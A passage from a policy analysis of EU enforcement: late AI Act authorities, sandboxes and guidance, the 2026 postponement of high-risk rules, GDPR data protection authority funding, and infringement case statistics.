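Governments clearly meet easier duties more often, but this pattern is little help in predicting which of them will be late. Italy and Hungary, the two countries that lagged on Article 77, were both among the nine that had finished the harder job by June 2026. Austria, by contrast, named 19 rights bodies and set up an AI service desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, which a 2023 government plan had marked out as a future market surveillance authority. By June 2026 the desk was open, but the government had not made the appointment.

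### What the Commission has done about it

The European Commission does not appear to have opened an infringement case over Article 70. In the digital section of its July 2026 package of infringement decisions, almost a year after the deadline, it announced only that it was taking Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court over a cybersecurity directive. Marcelin's March 2026 account of how countries were enforcing the AI Act noted the missing contact points but mentioned no case. The Commission may still have sent a letter to a government without announcing it, since these regular packages cover only key decisions.

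In September 2025, seven weeks after the deadline, 31 civil society organisations signed *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), an open letter coordinated by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. They wanted the Commission to press governments to pass their laws and give the authorities enough resources. In one heading, they accused the Commission of cheering the late governments on.

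The Commission does open cases over similar duties in other EU regulations. In the July 2026 package it sent Bulgaria a letter of formal notice, partly for not naming an authority under a 2019 regulation on chemicals that can be used to make homemade explosives. It also sent letters to Spain, France and Latvia because, about 18 months after the deadline, they had not notified it of their penalty rules under an EU regulation on the digital security of banks and other financial firms.

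The closest parallel came in November 2026. According to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026), the Commission sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to appoint authorities under the EU's Deforestation Regulation or to notify the Commission of them. The deadline had been 30 December 2023, almost three years earlier. At that pace, the first letters over Article 70 would go out in the summer of 2028, or in early 2027 at the pace of the financial rules. The Commission can move faster than that. Its letter to Spain under the Digital Services Act took only about five months.

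We can only guess why the Commission has held back over the AI Act. One plausible reason is the Digital Omnibus. In November 2025, three months after the deadline, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, which lawmakers later justified partly by the delays in appointing national authorities. It would have been awkward to sue governments for delays that were also an argument for postponement. The Commission may also have thought it reasonable to wait, since Germany and several smaller countries finished without a case against them. But three of the four countries that received letters over deforestation in November 2026 had also been behind on AI that June. Bulgaria and Greece had appointed no AI authority, and Poland's bill was waiting for the upper house.

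## Have the sandboxes been built and the guidance published?

In May 2026, three months before the deadline for every EU country to open an AI regulatory sandbox, only Spain had done so. The European Commission had also missed, by eight to 15 weeks, its legal deadlines for the code of practice on general-purpose models, the guidance on serious incidents and the guidelines on high-risk systems. That July, lawmakers gave the countries an extra year to open their sandboxes and postponed companies' high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028.

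### From application to exit report

Joining a sandbox is voluntary. A firm applies to the national authority, and if the authority accepts, they agree on a plan for a limited period of testing. The plan can include trials in real conditions, so a maker of recruitment software might let an employer try it on actual applicants.

The authority's staff advise the firm on the law and help it look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during the tests. If the system processes personal data, the data protection authority must take part in the supervision. If the staff find a serious risk that the firm cannot reduce, they can suspend or end the tests.

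Afterwards the authority writes an exit report and, if the firm asks, gives it written proof of what the firm did. Under the amended article, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, regulators and notified bodies must take these documents "positively into account", which should speed up a later assessment. As long as the firm keeps to the plan and follows the authority's advice in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act, but it still has to compensate anyone its experiments harm.

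All this takes skilled staff. Article 57 requires "sufficient resources" for the sandbox, but the law again sets no number. The two radio lawyers in the invented country could publish an application form and announce that their sandbox was open, but they could not tell the maker of the emergency-call software why the software had misjudged a cardiac arrest.

Regulatory sandboxes come from British financial regulation, where the first one opened in 2016. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), British firms that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times more investment than their peers, and the scheme cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. But the regulator chose which firms to admit and probably favoured promising ones, so the sandbox may explain only part of these gains.

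### The common rules

Countries could not finish their part until the Commission had done its own. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, it must adopt common rules on who can join a sandbox, how firms apply and leave, and on what terms. The rules are meant to keep the 27 sandboxes consistent. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) points out that one risk is companies shopping around for the least demanding regulator.

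The Act sets no date for these rules. The Commission published a draft in December 2025, eight months before the sandboxes were due. Under the draft, small firms would take part for free and authorities could recover their costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), was still commenting on the draft in March 2026. In April, Marcelin wrote that governments had to design their sandboxes and train staff without the common rules. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the rules since, and the July amendment requires them to cover how the sandboxes are governed as well.

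The member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general on 4 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The Commission had proposed them in September. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The principles are only a recommendation, so a government can ignore them, and the Commission still has to issue the binding rules for AI.

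### One sandbox in 27 countries

In August 2025, a year before the deadline, Spain had the only working AI sandbox. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans, according to a count that Marcelin cites. These figures add up to 26, so one country is missing. Nine months later there was still only one working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

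A few more sandboxes may have opened over the summer of 2026, but most countries would almost certainly have missed the original deadline of 2 August. Legally, no country missed it, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the deadline to 2 August 2027.

The count of one is open to dispute, since the Future of Life Institute described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025. The two sources may define sandboxes differently, because countries can run other kinds, which may advise firms on other laws and not meet Article 57's requirements. The AI Office has a duty to publish an up-to-date list of planned and existing AI sandboxes, which should settle such questions.

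Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. By December the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, had used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. The guidelines may matter more than the tests, because 12 systems are a tiny part of the market and an exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. Spain met the duty on paper with months to spare. The guidelines are some evidence that it also met the duty in substance, though they record what the agency learned, not whether the 12 systems became any safer.

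Spain did this without the Commission's common rules and before it had a notifying authority. Neither gap, then, made a sandbox impossible.

In Greece, the sandbox existed only in a bill. A parliamentary committee began debating the bill on 9 July 2026, 24 days before the original deadline, according to the Greek technology site Techmaniacs. A month earlier, Greece had been one of the six countries with no AI authority, though a caption on the site described it as one of the first to adopt the AI Act. Even if parliament had passed the bill that week, officials would still have had to staff an authority, write admission criteria and find the first firm.

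Late appointments of competent authorities probably explain much of the record. Article 57 makes these authorities responsible for setting up sandboxes, so a country that hasn't appointed one can't open a sandbox. Money for test sites seems to have been less of a problem. The Commission and member states have set aside more than €220 million over five years for large test facilities in farming, health care, manufacturing and cities, and an EU-funded project, EUSAiR, helps governments develop common methods.

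### The Commission's own deadlines

The Commission did best on documents for which the Act set no deadline. It published its guidelines on banned uses of AI two days after the bans took effect. The table shows when the first version of each document appeared.

| Document | Due | First version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on banned practices | No date; the bans applied from 2 February 2025 | 4 February 2025 | None in law |
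| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 weeks |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2025 | Draft, 26 September 2025 | 8 weeks to the draft |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft, 19 May 2026 | 15 weeks to the draft |
| Common rules for sandboxes | No date | Draft, December 2025 | None in law |
| Template for assessing effects on fundamental rights | No date; users of certain high-risk systems need it from 2 December 2027 | Draft, by November 2026 | None in law |

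Some delays left companies less time to prepare than others. The incident guidance was due a year before companies had to start reporting incidents, so a draft eight weeks late still left them about ten months. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from industry and civil society, came out only 23 days before model makers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to set common rules itself as a fallback may have helped to get the code finished, since model makers would probably rather sign a voluntary code than receive binding rules.

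The high-risk guidelines were the most important of the late documents. The Act allowed six months between the guidelines and the rules they explain, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies needed that time to work out whether the rules covered their products. The Commission missed the February date and then postponed publication again. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* (2026) counts this as a second missed deadline. Officials said they needed more time to consider the many comments they had received. The General Court had rejected a similar excuse in Sweden's case over hormone-disrupting chemicals, but no government seems to have brought such a case over the guidelines, and those without an AI authority of their own were badly placed to complain.

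The draft appeared on 19 May, 75 days before the rules were due to apply. Negotiators had already provisionally agreed to postpone them.

The draft looks useful in substance. Its 167 pages cover many borderline cases, and Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes some of them. Software that only checks a job applicant's professional licence against an official register may fall outside the high-risk rules, while software for wider background checks may not. A tool that assigns work by distance and availability is outside the rules, but one that considers workers' punctuality may be covered. Having a person review the output isn't enough to avoid the rules.

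Under the draft, general-purpose chatbots could also count as high-risk unless their documentation consistently rules out high-risk uses. The draft covers only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on what the makers and users of those systems have to do.

According to Secure Privacy (2026), a firm that sells compliance software, the Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026, and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. If it publishes them on the last day of 2026, they will be almost 11 months late.

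### Who owed the technical standards?

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. A system must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, for example, and the law leaves the technical detail to standards. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement. A company can comply in other ways, but it must then show itself that its methods are good enough.

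The Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which bring together Europe's national standards organisations, to write the standards. According to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, last updated in October 2026, it made the request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline. The others are still in development.

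The law sets no fine for a late standard, and it is hard to see whom it could fine, since the experts who write standards mostly work for companies and other organisations with an interest in the result. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", and a company that follows them gets the same legal presumption. But these were not available in time for August 2026 either.

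### A start date that depended on readiness

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would link the start of companies' duties to the help they were waiting for. The rules would apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, six months after the Commission decided that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available, and to AI inside regulated products, such as lifts, after 12 months. If the Commission made no decision, the rules would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

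If the Commission had declared the guidance ready on 1 March 2027, the maker of the recruitment software would have had to comply from 1 September 2027 and the maker of the lift from 1 March 2028. If the decision had come in September 2027, the six months would have run past the final date of 2 December 2027, and the software maker would have had to comply from that date.

The plan made sense because companies would get a fixed period to prepare with the guidance in hand, however late it was. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the plan would give "a bit more time" to work on guidelines, specifications or standards, as quoted in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). But no company could have known its compliance date until the Commission announced its decision. The Commission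 would also have judged whether its own guidelines were good enough, and could have delayed the rules by finishing the guidelines late.

Several governments wanted fixed dates. A Council working paper from March 2026 collects comments from 21 governments on a compromise text that had already replaced the moving start date with fixed ones. Denmark welcomed the change, and Ireland called a fixed and predictable timeline "essential". Denmark also noted that fixed dates would remove the link between the rules and the guidance, and asked for the guidance to be available at least six months before the rules applied. The preamble to the final law states only that the Commission should have its supporting measures in place "in due time".

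Lawmakers set fixed dates for the rules to start, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This gave companies certainty and the longest delay the Commission's proposal would have allowed.

### What the final law changed

The European Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The amendment went from proposal to law in eight months, while the Commission took 22 months to bring Spain to court over the Digital Services Act.

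*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the European Union's rules for stand-alone AI systems by 16 months and those for AI in products by 12. According to its preamble, the standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and keeping the August 2026 date would have risked raising companies' costs by more than it was worth.

The lateness was probably not the only cause of the postponement. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, and the amendment was part of a wider programme of cutting regulation. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Commission had put forward ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence. Some postponement might have come anyway, but if the guidance and authorities had been in place, its supporters would have had to argue that the rules themselves were too strict. That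 would have been harder so soon after the Act had passed.

The late public bodies did not get everything they wanted. According to the working paper, Germany, which had no AI authority at the time, suggested either extending the deadline for setting up national supervision or adding a standstill before the Commission could open infringement cases. Ireland asked the other governments to consider the suggestion, although it had appointed its own authorities months before. The suggestion does not seem to have been adopted. The appointment deadline stayed at 2 August 2025, so a country without an authority is still in breach.

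For the sandboxes, by contrast, lawmakers postponed the deadline, which gave firms time to test. The original Act had set the same day, 2 August 2026, for opening the sandboxes and for applying most high-risk rules, so a firm joining a sandbox that opened on the deadline would have had no time to test before it had to comply. Under the new dates, such a firm has four months if it makes a stand-alone system and a year if it makes a product with AI inside.

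The amendment also changed the Commission's deadlines and made one of its tasks lighter. The Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for companies' plans to monitor their systems after sale by 2 February 2026. It appears to have missed that deadline. Under the amendment, it must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, 19 months later. Lawmakers argued that a voluntary template would give companies more flexibility. Another new provision entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", again without giving a figure.

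### Should companies' duties wait for the guidance?

A company's case for waiting is easy to understand. In the spring of 2026, a small software firm had no final guidelines on whether its product was high-risk and no standards on how to comply. In many countries it also had no regulator to ask. If it had built its own compliance system, it might have had to rebuild it when the standards came out. A regulator could have fined it heavily for misreading the rules, which seems unfair when the authorities were late in explaining them.

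But the rules were clearer than this suggests. Lawmakers published the requirements and the list of high-risk uses in July 2024. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list, so its makers could tell it was covered without the guidelines. Missing guidelines are a problem for firms with borderline systems, and missing standards make compliance harder for everybody, but neither justifies giving the makers of plainly high-risk systems another 16 months without duties.

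Lawmakers could have chosen a milder option than postponing the duties on high-risk systems, which was to impose them from August 2026 and delay only the fines until the guidance was ready. The Act had taken a similar approach to general-purpose models. Their makers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could fine them only from August 2026. Companies would have objected, fairly, that customers could still sue them and that careful firms would pay for compliance while others waited. But the postponement also penalised careful firms, because those that had prepared for August 2026 had spent the money early.

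The delay mostly harms people who had no part in it. A job applicant rejected by a faulty ranking tool in 2027 can still rely on equality and data protection law. But the tool's maker does not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements for risk management, documentation and human oversight, which might have caught the fault before the tool went on sale.

Some effects of the delay will last beyond December 2027, because the high-risk rules generally do not apply to systems already on the market when they start, unless the maker significantly changes the design. The 2026 regulation makes clear that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a company that lawfully had one copy on sale before the cut-off can keep selling identical copies afterwards. If the cut-off has moved with the start of the rules, as seems to be the intention, a recruitment tool launched in November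 2027 can stay exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply from its first day on sale.

None of the public bodies whose lateness contributed to the postponement has been penalised for it. Whether the postponement encourages them to be late again depends partly on the Commission's next deadlines. The Commission has to publish guidelines for makers of products containing AI by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules for those products apply. The monitoring template is due only three months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply, and if it is late, companies can repeat their 2025 case for more time.

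## Did data protection authorities get the resources the GDPR promised?

The funding duties in the AI Act are too new to have much of a record, but the GDPR has imposed a similar duty since it began to apply on 25 May 2018. Its Article 52(4) requires every member state to give its data protection authority the staff, money and equipment it needs, but sets no penalty for a state that doesn't. Almost every authority has grown since then, some by a lot, but most still say they have too few resources. *GDPR in practice* (2024), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, concluded that the gaps the agency had described in 2010 were still there 14 years later.

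### What Article 52(4) requires

Under the GDPR, an authority must have the resources "necessary for the effective performance" of its tasks. Article 57 lists these tasks, which include handling complaints, investigating companies and public bodies on the authority's own initiative, advising on new laws and explaining people's rights to them. Whether the resources are enough therefore depends on the workload, so an authority whose budget doubles may still have too little if its complaints triple.

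This makes the duty a little firmer than the AI Act's call for "adequate" resources. But the GDPR sets no number of staff per complaint or inhabitant and no deadline for the funding. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require governments to report on what they provide. Most figures come from the authorities themselves, through surveys by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, and through the Commission's review of the GDPR every four years.

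Article 52 also contains an older duty not to interfere with the authority. Its members must act with "complete independence" and take instructions from nobody, and the authority must choose its own staff and have a separate public budget. The Commission has treated this duty very differently from the duty to provide resources.

### Budgets and staff went up

In its first review, in June 2020, the European Commission counted 42% more staff and 49% more money across all the authorities than in 2016. It still called their resources "not satisfactory overall", as FRA notes. Its *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) found that resources had improved. Between 2020 and 2024, staff grew at every authority except those of Czechia and Liechtenstein, and budgets grew at every authority except Greece's. Budgets grew by more than half in 13 member states.

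The table covers the authorities with more than 100 staff, counted as full-time posts, in the EDPB (2023) survey. Spain's authority is missing because it has no figure for 2024.

| Country | Staff, 2020 | Staff, 2024 | Change in staff | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 145 | 260 | +79% | +64% |
| Sweden | 89 | 140 | +57% | +58% |
| Bulgaria | 65 | 102 | +57% | +100% |
| Netherlands | 184 | 260 | +41% | +62% |
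| Poland | 254 | 344 | +35% | +84% |
| Italy | 134 | 178 | +33% | +67% |
| France | 225 | 298 | +32% | +39% |
| Germany (all authorities) | 912 | 1,095 | +20% | Not given |
| Hungary | 114 | 123 | +8% | +11% |
| Czechia | 109 | 108 | −1% | +8% |

The survey dates from December 2023, so the figures for 2024 are plans. The budget figures are also not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices in the EU rose by a little over a fifth between 2020 and 2024, and by much more in Hungary and Czechia. Budgets in Hungary, Czechia, Slovakia and Slovenia rose less than prices, and the Greek budget fell by 15%. These five authorities probably had less to spend in real terms in 2024 than in 2020.

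Some of the new money also paid for new work. Every authority has tasks outside the GDPR, such as supervising how the police use personal data, and the Czech authority puts 17% of its staff on work unrelated to data protection.

### Ireland and the Netherlands

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads the EU's cases against them. In 2017, the last full year before the GDPR applied, it had 85 staff and received 2,642 complaints, or about 31 per employee. By 2019, its staff had grown by 65% to 140, while annual complaints had grown by 173% to 7,215, or about 52 per employee.

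The government then kept hiring, and for a while the authority closed nearly as many cases as it received. In 2025, however, it received 16,160 new cases from individuals, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, up 12%, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. The gap was about 4,400 cases, compared with well under 1,000 in 2024.

If the Irish authority's staff stayed at the 260 planned for 2024, each employee had about 62 new cases in 2025, twice as many as in 2017. The comparison is rough, because "cases" seems to be a wider category than the complaints in the older figures. It is also a poor measure of the authority's most important work. In 2025 the authority finished four large inquiries and imposed fines of more than €530 million, and one decision about a social network can affect more people than thousands of individual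 complaints.

The Dutch government added staff to its data protection authority, so the workload per person probably fell between 2022 and 2025, despite a jump in complaints in the last of those years. *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, which implies about 7,700 in 2024. But the authority had already received 13,133 complaints in 2022, when it had only about 174 staff, or 76 complaints for each of them. With the 260 staff planned for 2024, the load in 2025 would have been about 52 per person.

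Complaints also rose sharply elsewhere in 2025. They rose 40% at the Luxembourg authority, according to Tageblatt's *Zahl der Beschwerden bei Datenschutzkommission stark angestiegen* (2026), and by over two thirds at the Belgian one, according to BRF's *Datenschutzbehörde meldet deutlich mehr Beschwerden wegen Verstößen*. The law firm DLA Piper counted 443 reports of GDPR violations a day across Europe, up 22%, according to Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds*.

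Part of the reason may be that complaints have become easier to write. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that people in Ireland use AI to compile their submissions, and that the commissioners have asked for "something short and to the point". If this continues, an authority could need more staff even if companies breach no more people's rights than before.

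### What the authorities say

In the EDPB's 2021 survey, only 18% of data protection authorities considered their overall budget sufficient, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. In the next survey, in 2022, three quarters reported insufficient funding, according to the headline of a Global Data Review article. In 2023, 20 of about 30 authorities called their funding insufficient. That year 23 said they had too few staff, compared with 24 in 2022, and only five considered their staffing adequate. In addition, 57% said they were not properly equipped to work on joint cases with other countries' authorities.

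These answers barely changed while staff numbers rose. Either the work grew about as fast as the resources, or authorities tend to say their resources are insufficient, however large they are. The head of a public body has good reason to say it needs more money and risks nothing by saying so. The surveys also have no common standard of what is enough.

FRA went into more detail, but its evidence has the same problem. At the Commission's request, it held 70 interviews across all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. It interviewed up to three people at each authority: the head, an official responsible for international cooperation and one responsible for complaints, investigations or sanctions. The overwhelming majority said their resources did not match their tasks. Interviewees considered the staff sufficient in only six countries. FRA did not fact-check these statements. Because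 it promised confidentiality, it does not name the countries when it describes a problem. The interviews are good evidence of how a shortage affects the work, but weaker evidence of its size.

The best reason to think that the complaints are more than lobbying, however, is that some governments have checked them. In Lithuania, the justice ministry's own auditors concluded in 2021 that the authority needed 32 more posts. According to the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022), it got 14. The Dutch justice ministry commissioned three studies, which confirmed that the Dutch authority had financial problems.

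In the interviews, managers at two authorities told FRA that their resources were sufficient rather than asking for bigger budgets, while their legal officers said they lacked the means to start some investigations.

Governments sometimes give an authority roughly what it asked for. In 2022 the Bulgarian authority said it needed over a third more staff, and by 2024 its planned staff had risen from 75 to 102, an increase of 36%. The Estonian authority had the worst figures in the 2022 survey. It could afford to fill only 16 posts and was losing more than 30% of its staff each year. By 2024 its budget was almost double that of 2020.

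Besides money, some authorities have trouble hiring and keeping staff. Italian law allowed the authority 200 staff in 2022, but only 139 were in place. In at least eight authorities, interviewees told FRA that IT specialists leave for the private sector once the authority has trained them. In some countries the authority has to hire through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists, and national rules may prevent it from paying more. A state that raises the budget but keeps these rules has formally met Article 52(4), but its authority may still lack the staff it needs.

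### What authorities drop when they are short of staff

Most short-staffed authorities put complaints first. FRA's interviewees said their authorities gave up or cut back public information campaigns, advice to companies, comments on draft laws and investigations on their own initiative. One said the authority would like to give unsolicited advice but never does. In two countries, travel costs confined investigations to the capital. Several authorities stayed away from EDPB working groups because they could not spare the staff or pay for travel.

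Authorities put complaints ahead of investigations they would start themselves because ignoring a complaint carries more legal risk. A person whose complaint goes unanswered for three months can sue the authority, but nobody can easily sue it for an investigation that it never started. Those investigations matter because people often do not know that a company or ministry is misusing their data and so never complain. Some interviewees feared that neglecting them also weakens oversight of governments, which decide the authorities' budgets.

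Most interviewees said that the GDPR requires a response to every complaint, including petty ones, and in two cases they admitted that their authority could not comply. So a state that underfunds its authority can cause the authority to break the law as well.

The European Commission is less sympathetic. It points out that the authorities are free to divide their resources among their tasks, and that many have found quicker ways to deal with complaints. Denmark's record supports this argument. Its authority redesigned its procedures, and its processing times fell from between two and four years in 2015 to less than a year in 2022. By the time of the Commission's second report, it had the shortest median time in the EU, one month, although its budget had grown by only 26% since 2020. Spain's authority makes people file complaints through an online form with a digital ID, and sorts them by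 severity with automated tools. It received more than 15,000 complaints in 2022 and closed them in a median of six or seven weeks.

Better procedures can free people for other work, but they can replace staff only up to a point. One interviewee said their authority had two IT experts, and a digital form doesn't help such an authority work out how an online platform processes data. Reorganisation can't do much for Slovakia's authority either, which described its staffing as very critical in 2022 and whose budget rose by only 6% in four years of high inflation.

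### The independence cases

The Commission has taken three states to court over the independence of their data protection authorities. All three cases fell under the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which also required "complete independence" but did not define it.

Germany let its regional governments oversee the bodies that supervised data protection in private companies. The Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2010, holding that the mere risk of political influence was enough. The Commission did not have to show that a government had ever interfered in a decision.

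In Austria, the official who ran the authority's daily business was a civil servant supervised by the Federal Chancellery. Chancellery staff worked in the authority's office, and the chancellor had an unlimited right to information about the authority's work. The Court found a breach in 2012. It also said that the equipment and staff a state gives the authority must not prevent it from acting independently, but it did not have to decide how much equipment and staff was enough.

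Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority at the start of 2012, more than two years before the commissioner's term was due to end. The EU Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that Hungary should have let the commissioner finish the term, which by then had less than six months left.

The Commission opened two cases against Belgium under the GDPR. In 2021 it objected that some members of the Belgian authority were not free from outside influence, because some had worked on government projects such as Covid-19 contact tracing. The other case concerned members' right to go to court if dismissed. Neither appears to have reached the Court of Justice, but the first reached a reasoned opinion within about five months, compared with ten months for Spain under the Digital Services Act.

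### The complaint about money

In April 2020 Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, complained to the Commission that the member states were breaching Article 52(4). It had surveyed the 28 national authorities, which then included Britain's, and found that only five had more than ten technical specialists and half had annual budgets under €5 million. Brave had a commercial interest, since it competes with companies that make money from personal data, but its figures broadly matched what the authorities told FRA about their shortage of experts.

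No infringement case seems to have followed. Two months after the complaint, the Commission published its first review, which judged the situation "not satisfactory overall" and called on governments to provide adequate resources. The European Parliament also called on them to meet their legal obligation. In a 2024 report, the Commission wrote that it had "consistently raised this issue with Member States". The report lists GDPR infringement cases against Belgium, and two more against Finland and Sweden over people's right to go to court when an authority does not handle their complaint. None of them concerns funding. The list gives only examples, but the report discusses the authorities' resources at length, so it would probably have mentioned a case about funding.

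In 2022 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for more money in the EU's 2023 budget. The Commission refused, according to the EDPB's *Lack of resources puts enforcement of individuals’ data protection rights at risk* (2022). The refusal did not breach Article 52(4), which binds only member states, but a government facing a case over its own authority's resources could have cited the refusal.

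### Why money is harder to take to court

The evidence in an independence case is usually a public document, such as a law that lets a minister supervise the authority or one that ends a commissioner's term early. In a funding case, the Commission would have to prove what an authority needs and that its resources fall short.

A judge deciding whether an authority has enough resources would first need a benchmark. In 2022 the Italian authority had about 209 complaints for each member of staff, the Dutch 76, the Spanish 69, the French 45 and the German authorities together 31, partly because countries count complaints differently. Even so, the German authorities, which had the fewest complaints per staff member of the five, told the EDPB that they could do only "a basic processing" of complaints, while the Spanish authority closed half of its complaints within six or seven weeks. A judge could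 not tell from these figures whether Germany has too few staff or Spain too many. The number of complaints can also nearly double in a year, as it did in the Netherlands.

A defendant government would also have several good answers. It could say that the authority had set the wrong priorities, and quote the Commission on authorities' freedom to set their own. It could say that the posts exist but nobody has applied for them. Or it could raise the budget by a few percent before the deadline in the reasoned opinion and argue that the breach is over. The remedy would also be less clear than when the Court finds that a law undermines independence, since the state can repeal such a law. If the Court found a budget too small, it would have to say how much was enough or leave the state to guess, and parliaments regard budgets as their own business.

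These problems make a case difficult but not impossible. Since a 2005 judgment about illegal waste dumps in Ireland, the Court has accepted that the Commission can prove a general and persistent failure from a pattern of individual examples. In a funding case, the examples could be complaints that waited for years and inspections that never took place. The Commission could choose a country where someone other than the authority has measured the shortfall. Lithuania would have been a good candidate in 2022, since its justice ministry had put the need at 32 posts and the state had granted fewer than half. FRA's interviews would be no use because they were confidential, which made people speak openly but means we can't tell which countries they were talking about.

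A cut is easier to judge than a long-standing shortage, and the German state of Baden-Württemberg plans to remove 40% of its data protection authority's posts, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Sparkurs in Baden-Württemberg*. The authority would lose about 27 of its almost 70 posts. The CDU, the state's centre-right party, considers the authority bloated, and Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Datenschutz in BW* reports that the coalition agreement provides for savings. The head of the authority, Tobias Keber, argues that the plan breaks EU law because the authority's tasks and workload are growing (LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Mehr Aufgaben, größere Arbeitslast, viel weniger Personal*). In late November 2026 he was still opposing the plan, warning that it takes a chainsaw to people's right to complain (Scheibchen 2026, *Baden-Württemberg will massiv beim Datenschutz kürzen*).

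Keber is defending his own budget, and the CDU could be right that the authority has more well-paid posts than it needs. But the state would have to explain how an authority that loses two fifths of its posts can still carry out all the tasks in Article 57 while complaints are rising across much of Europe. If the Commission took up the case, Germany as a whole would be the defendant, as it was in 2010, when the Court ruled on the independence of the same regional authorities.

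## Do infringement cases and fines make governments comply?

Most governments that the European Commission pursues for breaking EU law comply before a judge hears the case. But many take more than a year, and some would have complied without being pursued. The Court of Justice seldom imposes financial penalties. It had done so in 47 cases by the end of 2023, and in 16 of them the state was still breaking the law.

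### Where cases end

The Commission opened 9,051 infringement cases between 2012 and 2023 and closed 7,653 of them in the same period, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024). Only 3.5% of the closed cases were referred to court.

| Last step before the case closed | Cases closed | Share | Average time to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of formal notice | 5,645 | 73.8% | 1.2 years |
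| Reasoned opinion | 1,743 | 22.8% | 2.3 years |
| First court referral | 165 | 2.2% | 2.5 years |
| First judgment | 87 | 1.1% | 4.7 years |
| Letter after the first judgment | 13 | 0.2% | 6 years |
| Second referral or second judgment | 0 | 0% | None closed |

Almost two thirds of the 9,051 cases were about states missing the deadline to write a directive into national law. The Commission opens these cases by default, but it decides whether to open any other case, including one under a regulation such as the AI Act. Governments seem to resist those other cases more. About 8% of the closed cases that the Commission started on its own initiative went to court, compared with under 2% of those about missed deadlines.

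A closed case doesn't always mean that the government complied, because the Commission can close a case when the state has fixed only part of the problem, or none of it. In 2023 it closed over 1,000 cases, and DevelopmentAid's *Commission enforcement of EU law in 2023 brings benefits to people* attributes the closures to member states achieving compliance. But the auditors found that the Commission's Secretariat-General had encouraged departments that year to decide long-stuck cases or propose closing them, so the Commission had probably abandoned some of the cases it closed.

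The European Commission closed 554 infringement cases in 2025, two more than it opened (Bonini 2026, *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases*). That December it counted 664 open cases about single market rules, plus 576 about directives that states had not written into national law on time. The 664 cases had lasted 44.5 months on average. States that lost in court took an average of 64 months to comply with the judgment, about twice as long as five years earlier. The target was 18 months.

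The Commission causes part of the delay itself. In the informal talks that can precede a case, governments took about nine weeks on average to reply in 2023, within the ten weeks they are allowed. The Commission has the same time to assess the replies, but took 64 weeks. Its slowest department was DG CNECT, which is responsible for digital policy and includes the AI Office. Between 2012 and 2023, that department took two years on average to decide what to do with a complaint. The Commission's targets for its own work are not legally binding, so nobody can penalise it for missing them.

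### Ranking and the fall in late laws

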